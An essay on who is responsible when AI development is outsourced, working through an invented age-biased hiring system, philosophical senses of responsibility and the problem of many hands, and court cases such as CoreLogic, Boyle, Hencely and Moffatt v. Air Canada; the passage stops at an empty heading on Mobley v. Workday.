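# Who is accountable when AI development is outsourced: clients, vendors and the problem of many hands

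## How outsourced AI work is divided, and what it means to be responsible for it

In outsourced AI development, one organisation builds an AI system to meet goals that another has set. The client commissions or buys the system and specifies its purpose. The vendor builds, adapts or supplies it. Vendors often start from a general-purpose model that a third company, the model provider, has trained. Both vendors and model providers hire subcontractors for parts of the work, such as labelling data. The deployer, usually the client, uses the finished system on real people.

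When a system made this way harms someone, each party can blame another. The client never saw the code, the vendor built what the client ordered, and the model provider never heard of the project. Interviews suggest that engineers also see responsibility as divided, so this is more than a legal tactic. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), drawing on interview research by Widder and Nafus, describes people who accept responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who should answer for the harm in such cases, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

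### An invented case: the hiring system

In a fictional case, a freight company takes eleven weeks on average to fill an office job. Its head of personnel asks a vendor for a system to "cut time to hire". The vendor adapts a model provider's language model, and a subcontractor labels 40,000 of the company's past applications to train it. A year after launch, the average has fallen to five weeks, but the system has also rejected several hundred qualified applicants over the age of fifty, and no recruiter read their applications.

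| Step | The decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hiring should be faster. Nobody writes down what must not get worse. | Client |
| Specification | Each application gets a score from 0 to 100 for its likeness to past ones that led quickly to an offer. | Vendor proposes, client signs |
| Data | Which past applications to use, and what makes one "strong" | Client hands over the files, vendor writes the labelling instructions, subcontractor's workers apply them |
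| Training | Which general-purpose model to adapt, and how | Vendor; the model provider chose the original training data long before |
| Testing | What to measure. The tests compare men with women and leave out age. | Vendor |
| Settings | The score below which rejection is automatic: 60 by default, later 75 | Vendor sets the default, client raises it |
| Use | Whether a person reads rejected applications | Client, as deployer |

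The harm starts with the labels. The vendor's instructions told the subcontractor's workers to mark an application "strong" if it looked like those that had led quickly to an offer. The company's recruiters had always moved fastest on short, tidy applications, which people with thirty years of work behind them rarely send. Nobody in the chain decided to reject older people, but the model learned to mark down long careers, even though it had no field for age. For example, a 57-year-old woman who could do the job well scores 68, when she would have scored 80 if the labels had tracked ability to do the job. A recruiter would still have read her application at the default cut-off of 60, but the cut-off is now 75, so she gets a form letter.

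Real projects are less orderly than the table. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes machine learning as a pipeline in which the people who formulate the problem may hand it to others to implement, and those people may borrow a model design from another company. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they chose themselves. If none is good enough, they go back and start again, so bias in the data can grow during model selection. Informal requirements make matters worse. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, gives the example of asking a system to recognise British road signs in typical weather. Nobody can fully test that requirement because nobody has fully defined it. A requirement to "cut time to hire" is easy to measure, but it leaves out nearly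 everything else the company wants from hiring.

### Five senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts four of them to AI: causal, role, legal and moral. A fifth sense, accountability, comes mostly from political science.

**Causal responsibility** means having been a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or the main one. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory: a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The labels lowered the applicant's score by twelve points, and the client's new cut-off was above her score. Without either one, a recruiter would have read her application, so both count as causes. Many people also count as causes under this test, including the worker who labelled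 applications for piece rates. For Porter and colleagues, a causal link only makes someone a candidate for blame or liability. They object to NHS England guidance that investigators of patient-safety incidents should avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. They argue that investigators cannot find out how the harm came about without discussing causes.

**Role responsibility** consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. For example, the vendor's test lead has the task of testing, and the head of personnel has a duty to ensure that hiring is lawful. Ryan and colleagues adopt a short list of role failures from earlier safety engineering: nobody has the task, two people have it, or nobody has told the holder about it. At the freight company, nobody had the task of checking for age effects, because the client assumed the vendor would handle testing and the vendor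 assumed the client would handle employment law. Holding a role does not make someone blameworthy for whatever goes wrong within it, and Porter and colleagues criticise UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics for wording that implies it does. They also hold that a role is fair only if it is clear, suited to the need, feasible, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. A test lead's role does not meet the last condition if it combines a fixed delivery date with an open-ended duty of care.

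**Moral responsibility** is being open to justified blame or praise. Porter and colleagues distinguish being the author of an act from deserving blame for it. A person who is the author of an act owes an explanation of their reasons, but may not deserve blame, because the reasons may turn out to be good. Porter and colleagues take the standard view that an AI system can be neither the author of an act nor to blame for it. Philosophers dispute whether a company is a moral agent. Porter and colleagues adopt a weak version of the idea, in which a company's agency reduces to that of its members, so "the vendor is to blame" is shorthand for a claim about people at the vendor.

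**Accountability** means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The definition goes back to the political scientist Mark Bovens, who described accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum", the party the actor answers to. Cooper and colleagues draw four questions from Bovens: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the hiring case, "to whom" is the difficult question. The head of personnel answers to the company's board, the vendor to the client, and the subcontractor to the vendor. Even if all of these relations work well, none of them requires anyone to answer to the rejected woman.

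**Liability** is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The most common basis for it in English-style legal systems is negligence, where a claimant must show that the other party owed a duty of care, broke it, and caused harm by doing so. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show fault, so the freight company could owe money even if everyone in it had behaved well. It is also possible for a person at the vendor to deserve blame without owing anything.

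### The conditions for blame, and the problem of many hands

A person is usually to blame for a harm only if they helped cause it, knew or should have known that such harm was likely, controlled their own conduct, and had a reasonable alternative. Writers group these conditions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists a causal connection, knowledge of possible consequences, and freedom to act. Porter and colleagues add that a person deserves blame only for falling short of a duty or a standard that others could reasonably expect.

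Most of the conditions for responsibility can be met to different degrees. The labelling worker contributed but could not see what the labels were for, and would have lost the work by refusing. The vendor's test lead could have estimated ages from graduation years in an afternoon. The head of personnel could have asked what the score measured before raising the cut-off, but did not. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility along a supply chain in roughly this way, according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This requires finding out what each party knew and controlled, which is a large part of the difficulty.

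The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for the result to any of them. One common response holds the person at the top responsible for everything, and another blames the organisation as a whole. Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility, and defended a personal kind based on what each individual caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials can offer excuses under each criterion, and much of Thompson's argument shows how often those excuses fail.

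Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines common excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because, if it cleared one person, it would clear each of the others too, and no one would count as having caused the outcome. Thompson instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. So in the hiring case, the model provider does not cease to be a cause merely because the vendor could have used a rival's model, though whether the provider did anything wrong is a separate question. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive who did not foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure is not excused if strong incentives to finish fast made such lapses probable. Officials who say they had no choice mostly mean that they disliked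 their options, so judging them fairly requires identifying which options were realistic.

Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. Nobody is the author of "the environmental harm from the oil spill", but somebody failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, nobody is the author of the hiring system's discrimination against older applicants, but somebody left age out of the test plan, and it is probably possible to identify who did so and when.

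Thompson concedes that this only goes so far, because after a large disaster the faults of all the individuals, added together, can still look small beside the damage. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) therefore proposes naming particular people after a failure to oversee how the organisation works. They would have a duty to monitor it and to change it or recommend changes, so that it is clear whom to blame next time. Such overseers need to be both independent and well informed, but these requirements conflict because the best information comes from friends inside the organisation. Thompson also notes, with some irony, that the proposal adds more hands. It fits a single organisation better than a supply chain. The freight company's board can appoint an overseer within the company, but nobody has that authority over the vendor, the model provider and the subcontractor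 together unless contracts or legislation create it.

### Four barriers to accountability in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software and identified three other barriers to accountability. In 2022 Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, re-examined how the four barriers apply to machine learning.

The problem of *many hands* arises at several levels in software. No one person in a company makes all the development decisions; separate groups, some of them outside the company, write separate modules; programs depend on other programs; and hardware can fail too. Machine learning adds another level, because a vendor now builds in a pre-trained model that is itself the work of many hands. Its makers designed it for general use, and harm can arise from the mismatch when the vendor puts it to one specific use. If the provider never properly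 stated what the model was suitable for, Cooper and colleagues think that failure could be partly to blame. They regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, a more hopeful view than in much of the later literature.

*Bugs* are errors that programmers describe as inevitable. In 1996 that was often an excuse, but it is more plausible now because a statistical model will always get some cases wrong. A skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy misses some tumours, and its developers can say they warned everyone that it would. Cooper and colleagues distinguish such errors from those caused by a faulty premise about what to model. The hiring system's score of 68 for the 57-year-old woman is an error of the second kind. The system reproduced the labels faithfully, so the vendor could report excellent accuracy while the harm continued.

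*The computer as scapegoat* refers to the habit of blaming the machine. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the harm but intends nothing. In machine learning, the error rate can also be a scapegoat. If a system stays within its promised error rate, its makers can treat the rate as a property of the system, even though people chose it. Cooper and colleagues point out that a developer can switch between excuses, calling an individual error a bug and, when that excuse fails, replying that the model is performing to specification.

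*Ownership without liability* describes an industry that claims strong property rights in its products but disclaims responsibility for their effects, often in terms of service that users click through. Cooper and colleagues add that vendors now refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy, and that makers of automated vehicles and devices shift blame onto users.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds another barrier that is important in outsourcing. Nobody has properly worked out what designers and clients owe one another. Designers blame clients for inadequate specifications, and clients expect designers to accept responsibility when things go wrong. One remedy the entry reports, from Johnson and Mulvey, is to model the relationship on that between a professional and someone who relies on the professional's expertise.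 Under that norm, a vendor could not simply fill the order, but would have to tell the freight company what a fast-hiring score was likely to do.

None of this work measures how often the excuses succeed. It relies on conceptual arguments and chosen examples. Cooper and colleagues do give one example that runs against their own pessimism. Many computer scientists traced discriminatory outputs to biased data and built training methods to withstand it, when they could have dismissed the outputs as bugs or as an unavoidable result of statistics. Their work raised the standard that others have to meet. What counts as unavoidable can change within a few years, and the standard for negligence changes with it.

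### Three problems behind "no one is responsible"

People who say that no one is responsible for a harm may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

They may mean that **nobody is responsible**. Ibo van de Poel and co-authors define the problem of many hands as a case where the collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of the individuals can, according to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Philosophers call this a responsibility void, and they disagree about whether true voids exist. The hiring case would come close to one if the vendor had tested carefully for age effects and found none, the client had kept the default cut-off, and the pattern had come from an interaction between two components that no competent person would have predicted.

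They may mean that **someone is responsible but nobody can tell who**. Suppose someone at the freight company changed the cut-off from 60 to 75 through a shared account, and the system kept no log. That person may well have done something blameworthy, but nobody can identify them. The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that moral responsibility remains in such a case, since many of those involved could have acted differently. In hiring, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes employers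 who cannot get the applicant data they need for mandated audits, and so cannot tell whether discrimination comes from a platform's filtering or from their own tools. It recommends, among other things, recording what each party contributed to the training data, the model's design, its fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and its configuration.

Or they may mean that **everyone knows who did it and nobody can make them answer for it**. Suppose an email shows that the vendor's project manager removed the age comparison from the test plan to save two weeks. The rejected woman has no contract with the vendor, the client is happy with its five weeks, and no regulator has asked. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of conditions under which accountability for AI fails, distinguishes the dilution of responsibility within and between organisations from blame deflection, in which actors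 push accountability onto other actors, users or the AI system. Deflected blame tends to fall on the person closest to the harm. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, a court sentenced the safety driver for endangerment. Uber settled with the family, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but object that the driver alone carried the liability while omissions further up, such as a weak safety culture, escaped legal scrutiny.

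One way to tell the three apart is to imagine every email, log and contract in the chain becoming public. If that would reveal who was responsible, the problem was identification, and better records would have prevented it. If the responsible party was already known, records will change little, and the injured person needs a forum with power over that party. There is a void only if no one would meet the conditions for blame even after full disclosure, and compensation then has to come from a rule that does not depend on fault. Voids are rarer than they look because, as Thompson points out, ignorance can itself be negligent. At the freight company, nobody had checked whether the system was rejecting older applicants, so nobody knew that it was.

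## The view that the client is responsible because it sets the goal

If the freight company had never asked for faster hiring, nobody would have built the system that turned away the 57-year-old applicant. That makes the client an obvious candidate for responsibility, but it proves too much, because she would also have been safe if the model provider had never gone into business. A better version of the view rests on four premises:

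1. The client chooses the purpose, and with it the people the system will affect.
2. The client takes the benefit. The freight company gets its five-week average.
3. The client can refuse the output. It can overrule a score, switch the system off or decline to buy it.
4. The client makes the final decision about the person affected.

The conclusion is that the client should answer for a wrongful decision, whoever wrote the software.

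The strongest of these premises are the client's power to refuse and its final decision, because blame requires control and causation. The freight company had both powers, and it raised the cut-off to 75 and let rejections go out unread. The other premises are weaker. Filling jobs faster is an innocent purpose, so choosing it is hardly a fault, although failing to say what must not get worse may be. Benefit is a better reason for making someone pay than for blaming them, and the vendor also benefited, through its fee.

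### The CoreLogic ruling

In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit relied on something like the fourth premise to clear a vendor in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*. The case concerned CrimSAFE, a product that landlords use to check applicants for criminal records. CrimSAFE is a database with filters and no trained model, but it divides the work between client and vendor much as an AI system does.

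Carmen Arroyo rented a one-bedroom flat in a Connecticut building managed by WinnResidential. In 2015 an accident left her son Mikhail with a severe brain injury, and in April 2016 she applied to move to a larger flat so that he could live with her. WinnResidential ran his details through the screening tool CrimSAFE, which returned "Record(s) Found", and rejected him. Arroyo did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which the court there later withdrew. In June 2017, ten days after a hearing before Connecticut's human rights commission, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in. It also settled with his mother.

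Arroyo then sued CoreLogic, the vendor, arguing that screening by criminal record disproportionately affects Hispanic applicants. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, made the same claim for African American applicants. The appeals court held that the group had no standing to sue because spending money to oppose CoreLogic did not count as an injury. It also rejected claims about CoreLogic's refusal to give Arroyo her son's file without a properly sealed document.

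CrimSAFE searched records from more than 800 jurisdictions, and the landlord decided which records counted. The landlord could filter them by type of offence, by severity or outcome (such as a felony conviction or a lesser charge), and by age, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. It also chose who saw the full record, what message accompanied a match, and whether a match led to rejection. By default, every new user could see the full record. WinnResidential had switched this off for on-site staff because its executives worried that leasing commissions would sway them. It had kept the default message, with instructions for staff to verify that the records applied to the applicant and then follow the building's own policy. The leasing agent had no access to the records, did not follow these instructions, and told Arroyo only that the application had failed.

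The Fair Housing Act forbids making housing unavailable because of race or national origin. Instead of proving intent, a plaintiff can show that a practice harms a protected group more than others without a legitimate reason, but must first show that the defendant's practice caused the effect. The trial court had held that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic. The appeals court disagreed, noting that banks, estate agents and municipalities can all be liable under the Act. It still found CoreLogic not liable, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the company's practice caused the effect.

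The court applied the "first step" rule, under which a defendant is liable only for injuries that occur at the first step after its conduct. CoreLogic supplied the platform, but WinnResidential then configured it, selected the relevant records and decided on the application, so the denial came several steps later. CoreLogic could have foreseen the denial, but foreseeability alone does not satisfy the rule. Arroyo objected that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving out charges that never led to a conviction. The court replied that federal law lets screening companies report such charges for seven years, and that a duty to withhold lawful information would extend liability far beyond the first step.

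Arroyo's last argument was the "cat's paw" theory from employment law, named after a fable in which a monkey uses a cat's paw to pull chestnuts out of a fire. In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), a biased supervisor made false complaints about an employee, and a vice president believed them and fired him. The Supreme Court held that the employer could be liable for the supervisor's bias even though someone else made the decision. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic was in the supervisor's position. The appeals court disagreed because the theory covers a decision-maker who acts as a mere conduit for another's discrimination. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information and told the landlord to apply its own policies, and the landlord had chosen which information mattered, so any discrimination in those policies had not come from CoreLogic.

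The ruling supports the client view less than it first appears to, because it cleared the vendor without finding against the client. Arroyo had already settled with WinnResidential, so no court decided whether the landlord broke the law. The first-step rule is also much narrower than ordinary causal responsibility. CoreLogic's report was a necessary part of what happened to Mikhail Arroyo, and it would count as a cause under the test that Porter and colleagues use.

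### The landlord's trust in the vendor

In its answer to the state complaint, WinnResidential denied knowing "the facts behind the criminal background findings" and cited its "trust" in CoreLogic's reports as the reason. It did not describe itself as the party in control, but CoreLogic relied on its client's power to decide. Meanwhile, according to the plaintiffs, Mikhail Arroyo spent an extra year in a nursing home.

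That trust had some basis. The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which supported Arroyo on appeal, points out that landlords could filter only by 36 categories of offence that CoreLogic had drawn up. It also quotes CoreLogic's marketing, which promised to free a landlord's staff "from interpreting criminal records". In 2020 the trial court noted that one of the categories combined certain traffic accidents with vandalism and property damage, so a landlord could not exclude vandals without also excluding people who had been in accidents. Partly for that reason, it concluded at that stage that a reasonable factfinder could find CoreLogic a proximate cause of the denial. After a ten-day trial, the court decided that the landlord's control mattered more, and the appeals court agreed.

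WinnResidential's ignorance is a poor excuse. It had chosen the filters, and its managers could have opened the record and seen one unproven charge of shoplifting. The leasing agent could not open it, but only because WinnResidential had arranged it that way. Thompson's rule that negligent ignorance is no excuse seems to apply.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to a trained model. A landlord who tells CrimSAFE to report charges from the past seven years knows what that means. The freight company's cut-off was just as simple to change, but the company did not know what the number measured, so when it raised the cut-off it unknowingly applied the preference hidden in the vendor's labels. That made the company closer to a mere conduit than the trial showed WinnResidential to be, and job applicants have made a related argument against a software vendor in Mobley v. Workday. Even so, the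 freight company chose to act on a number it did not understand.

### Builders who follow a specification

The client view can also draw support from the law on when a builder is excused for having done what the client ordered. The best-known American case is the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the manufacturer had designed the escape hatch badly, because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded $725,000.

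By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature in question. The third removes an incentive to hide risks. Without it, a manufacturer could lose the contract by mentioning a risk but would owe nothing if it hid one. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to clarify whether it had applied the right standard to the evidence.

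The majority in Boyle limited contractors' liability because choosing military designs is a matter of government discretion, and suits against contractors would interfere with that discretion and push the cost back onto the government. A private client has no such discretion to protect, so Boyle does not establish that following orders excuses a builder in general. Justice Brennan, dissenting, observed that the family could have sued if the manufacturer had designed the same hatch for a commercial firm. Some state courts do give builders for private clients a narrower defence against negligence claims, but it fails if the client's design was so obviously dangerous that a competent contractor would have refused to follow it.

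Boyle also does not move liability to the client. Where the defence succeeds, the contractor escapes liability and the government usually keeps its own immunity. Someone in the position of Boyle's father then has nobody to sue, so the doctrine does little to help anyone who wants to hold the client accountable.

### Whether "reduce fraud" is a specification

Suppose a benefits agency asks a vendor for a system to "reduce fraud". The Boyle majority discussed a similar case, in which the government buys an air-conditioning unit and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer can meet the contract and also include a safety feature that state law requires, so it remains liable if it leaves the feature out. Similarly, the vendor could reduce fraud and also test how often the system accuses honest people.

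"Reduce fraud" is less precise than a cooling capacity, which a buyer can measure. Someone has to decide whether an honest mistake on a form counts as fraud, and whether success means money recovered, claims stopped or convictions. If the agency leaves these choices to the vendor, the vendor writes the specification for the agency's goal. If the agency instead ordered the vendor to stop payment whenever two claimants share a bank account, the rule would stop payments to many married couples, and the fault would lie in the agency's own design.

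| Condition in Boyle | "Reduce fraud" | "Stop payment if two claimants share a bank account" |
|---|---|---|
| Client approved reasonably precise specifications | No. The vendor chooses the data, the definition of fraud and the cut-off. | Yes |
| Product conformed to them | There is nothing definite to conform to. | Anyone can check. |
| Vendor warned of dangers only it knew about | Only if it had looked for any | The vendor should mention married couples if the agency has overlooked them. |

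The US Supreme Court has since confirmed the narrow reading in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), which arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, and had screened and approved this man despite knowing of his past links to the Taliban. But it had also told Fluor to supervise him, and an army investigation found that Fluor had let him walk around the base alone and sign out tools he did not need. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the blast, sued Fluor for negligence. The Court let the suit go ahead by six votes to three. It read Boyle as protecting a contractor that did exactly what the government had directed. A contractor that the government asks for a result can still be sued over its method if the government did not specify that method.

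Most AI projects fall between the two briefs in the table. At the freight company, the vendor proposed the score and the client signed. Boyle requires only that the client approve the specification, and Brennan warned that approval might be a rubber stamp from an official who never noticed the defect. The risk is greater with a trained model, because the person who signs may understand every word of the document and still not see how the model will affect older applicants. The third condition is similarly weak because it covers only dangers that the supplier knew about, so a vendor that never tested for age effects had nothing to report.

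The Court rejected a stricter rule from another appeals court. Under that rule, a contractor that took more than a minimal part in the design would escape liability only if it had warned of the risks in time, described the alternatives it could reasonably be expected to know, and received clear authority to go ahead. The majority conceded that this rule might be reasonable for ordinary injury claims, but thought it would discourage contractors from helping with design. The stricter rule seems better for AI, because vendors nearly always help with the design, and a client that goes ahead after hearing the risks and alternatives can fairly be held accountable for that decision.

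### Chatbots and the deployer's own voice

The client view is strongest when the system speaks to the public in the client's name. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the time limit. He did not receive the reduction, although an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

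In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this a remarkable submission because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The member found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

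This was a small-claims decision from a provincial tribunal in British Columbia. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a lawyers' mailing list, cautioned that the decision was low-level and its analysis superficial. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and no vendor took part. The decision therefore settles who answers to the customer, but not whether the airline could have recovered the money from whoever built the chatbot. That question hardly mattered to Moffatt, who needed only one claim against one company.

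In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) argues that an AI agent is an agent of the person or organisation that deploys it, and that the law should treat it as one. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors, and a company whose human agent signs a contract is bound by it. If companies could blame faulty AI in the same situations, they would have a reason to replace staff with software that is cheaper and relieves them of liability. Schneier starts from a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

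The incentive argument is a good answer to the excuse that the machine did it, but it is less helpful for deciding between client and vendor. Google both built and published its summaries, so the German case could not separate the two roles. In the human analogy, too, an employer's liability does not cancel that of a careless employee or of the agency that supplied them. The argument shows that the deployer should not escape responsibility, but others may also be responsible.

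English law reaches a similar result on different grounds. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a non-binding statement from a panel of lawyers under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, who published the final version in July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, the panel concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. Vicarious liability means answering for a wrong committed by another legal person, which an AI is not. A company can still be liable for its own carelessness in using an AI, or for an employee's. Schneier's comparison with a human agent therefore works as a proposal about who should pay, but an English claimant would have to argue the case differently.

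### Clients that cannot inspect what they buy

A client usually holds the results of its own decisions, and often nobody else does, which weakens any claim that it had no means of checking. The freight company could have read fifty rejected applications, or compared the graduation years of the people it rejected with those of the people it interviewed. It did not need the model's weights, and could not have learned much from them even if the vendor had handed them over.

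This answer is less convincing for a small client. A bakery with twelve employees has too few applicants for any pattern to show. It can decline to use the product, as the third premise requires when in doubt, but if every rival product is equally closed, it must then go without one. Professionals who refuse may even face a legal risk. Mishcon de Reya note the taskforce's warning that professionals could be liable for *failing* to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. A doctor in that position is less free to refuse than the argument assumes.

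### Independent contractors and duties that stay with the client

The common law contains an older objection to the client view. An employer is liable for the negligence of its employees in the course of their work, but someone who hires an independent contractor is ordinarily not liable for the contractor's negligence. A householder who hires a competent roofer does not have to compensate a passer-by whom the roofer hits with a tile. The usual justification is that the client says what it wants and the contractor controls how the work is done. An AI vendor is normally an independent contractor, so under this rule the client is not liable for the vendor's mistakes merely because it set the goal.

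The rule protects clients less than it might seem to, because it covers only the contractor's negligence. Clients remain liable for their own, such as choosing an incompetent vendor or giving dangerous instructions. A client that also deploys the system is acting itself, as the freight company was when it used the system it had paid for to reject people. The rule matters more when the vendor runs the whole service and the client never handles the output.

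Some duties also stay with the client whoever does the work. Under these "non-delegable" duties, the client can hand over the task but remains liable if the contractor does it badly. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm that the duty was meant to prevent, even if using the AI was not negligent. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the taskforce added this discussion after the consultation draft, which covered only vicarious liability. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that NHS trusts will therefore owe a non-delegable duty when they use AI.

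Suppose a hospital checks a scan-reading system as carefully as anyone could before buying it, but the system misses a tumour because the vendor was careless with its training data. Under the ordinary rule for contractors, the patient would have to pursue the vendor, whereas a non-delegable duty lets the patient claim from the hospital. The duty gives the patient a defendant who is easy to find. The hospital is not to blame for the error, and the duty does not imply that it is.

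Neither of the taskforce's examples covers someone a company declines to hire or house. The rejected applicant in the freight case would have to rely on discrimination law or on the duties that newer legislation places on deployers.

The client view is also harder to apply to more autonomous systems. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce said that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when operating by itself. This weakens the fourth premise, because a client that leaves scoring, rejection and the letter to the system no longer decides on each applicant separately. However, the client has still decided to let the system run that way and can stop it.

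## The view that the vendor is responsible because it builds the system

The freight company wanted faster hiring, but it never asked for a system that marked down long careers. The vendor introduced that preference when it proposed the score and wrote the labelling instructions. Most goals have to be translated into something measurable before anyone can train a model on them, and the vendor usually chooses the measure. When the measure is a poor substitute for the client's goal, the vendor has made the mistake, even if the client approved the measure.

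The vendor also tends to know the system best. It knows which data it used, which tests it ran and which it skipped, so it can warn the client or turn the work down before anyone is harmed. The vendor may lose a contract by refusing, but a company with several clients can bear that more easily than a labelling worker can bear losing piece work.

Scale is another reason to hold the vendor responsible, because its mistake can affect applicants at every client that uses the product, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only one company's applicants. Workday, an American company that sells recruitment and personnel software, says that more than 11,500 organisations use its products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news site's summary of court filings. Applying elsewhere is little help to someone unfairly rejected if the next employer uses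 the same scores. The vendor can also fix a mistake for all its clients with one correction. When a client is as small as the bakery with twelve employees, the vendor may be the only party that could gather enough applications to see a pattern.

### What developers owe to people affected by later uses

A common objection is that a vendor cannot foresee everything that clients will do with its product. To help decide when that matters, *When AI Moves Downstream*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, distinguishes two models of a developer's responsibility for what others later do with the software. Under the "fixed history" model, the developer has little responsibility. For example, someone who writes a good compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, is barely responsible for the programs that other people compile with it. Under the "chained history" model, the developer shares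 responsibility for later effects, good and bad. The paper's example is software that estimates whether a tiny DNA sample matches any of a set of known ones.

The choice of model depends on five features of the software:

- how closely it works with the hardware;
- how risky it is;
- how sensitive its data are;
- how much the developer controls or knows about its future users;
- whether its purpose is general or special.

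The freight company's system fits the chained model well. The vendor built it from people's job histories for a single purpose, and its output affects whether those people get work.

The framework assigns no weights to the five features, so two careful people could disagree about a mixed case. It also implies, as Grodzinsky and colleagues hold, that developers with less control over who uses their software bear more responsibility, even though control is normally a condition for blame. Presumably this is because releasing risky software to anyone who wants it is itself a choice the developer controls.

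Grodzinsky and colleagues apply Goetze's idea of "vicarious responsibility" to uses that a developer could not have foreseen. A developer may feel ashamed of a harm and accountable for it without being to blame, somewhat as parents do when their child hurts someone. This might be the position of a contributor to open-source machine-learning code that a stranger later misuses. But someone who writes software for hijacking heart pacemakers is directly culpable if a murderer uses it. Most developers fall somewhere between these two. According to the paper, they have a duty to anticipate problems with a learning system before releasing it and to reduce the risks. If they neglect this duty, their responsibility is more than vicarious.

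Lack of foresight therefore excuses a vendor only for problems that it would have missed even with reasonable effort. The freight company's vendor had one client and one use to consider, and it had the past applications. It had already compared the scores of men and women, so it knew how to run such a test and why one might be needed.

The model provider has a better excuse, because it had never heard of the freight company. Grodzinsky and colleagues nonetheless place large language models under the chained model, because their developers choose the training text, and any bias in it can pass into later uses. This seems right as a general rule, but it would not make the provider answerable for the 57-year-old applicant's score, because the harm in her case came from the vendor's labels.

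Developers do not always feel answerable for how their software is later used. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Widder and others of people working on open-source deepfake software, which produces fake images or video of real people. Some said that their licence prevented them from controlling later uses, that someone else would build the same thing anyway, or that software is merely a tool and its ethics are up to the user. Thompson's reply to "someone else would have" applies here. A commercial vendor cannot use the licence excuse, because it can restrict use by contract and can decline to sell.

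### Mobley v. Workday

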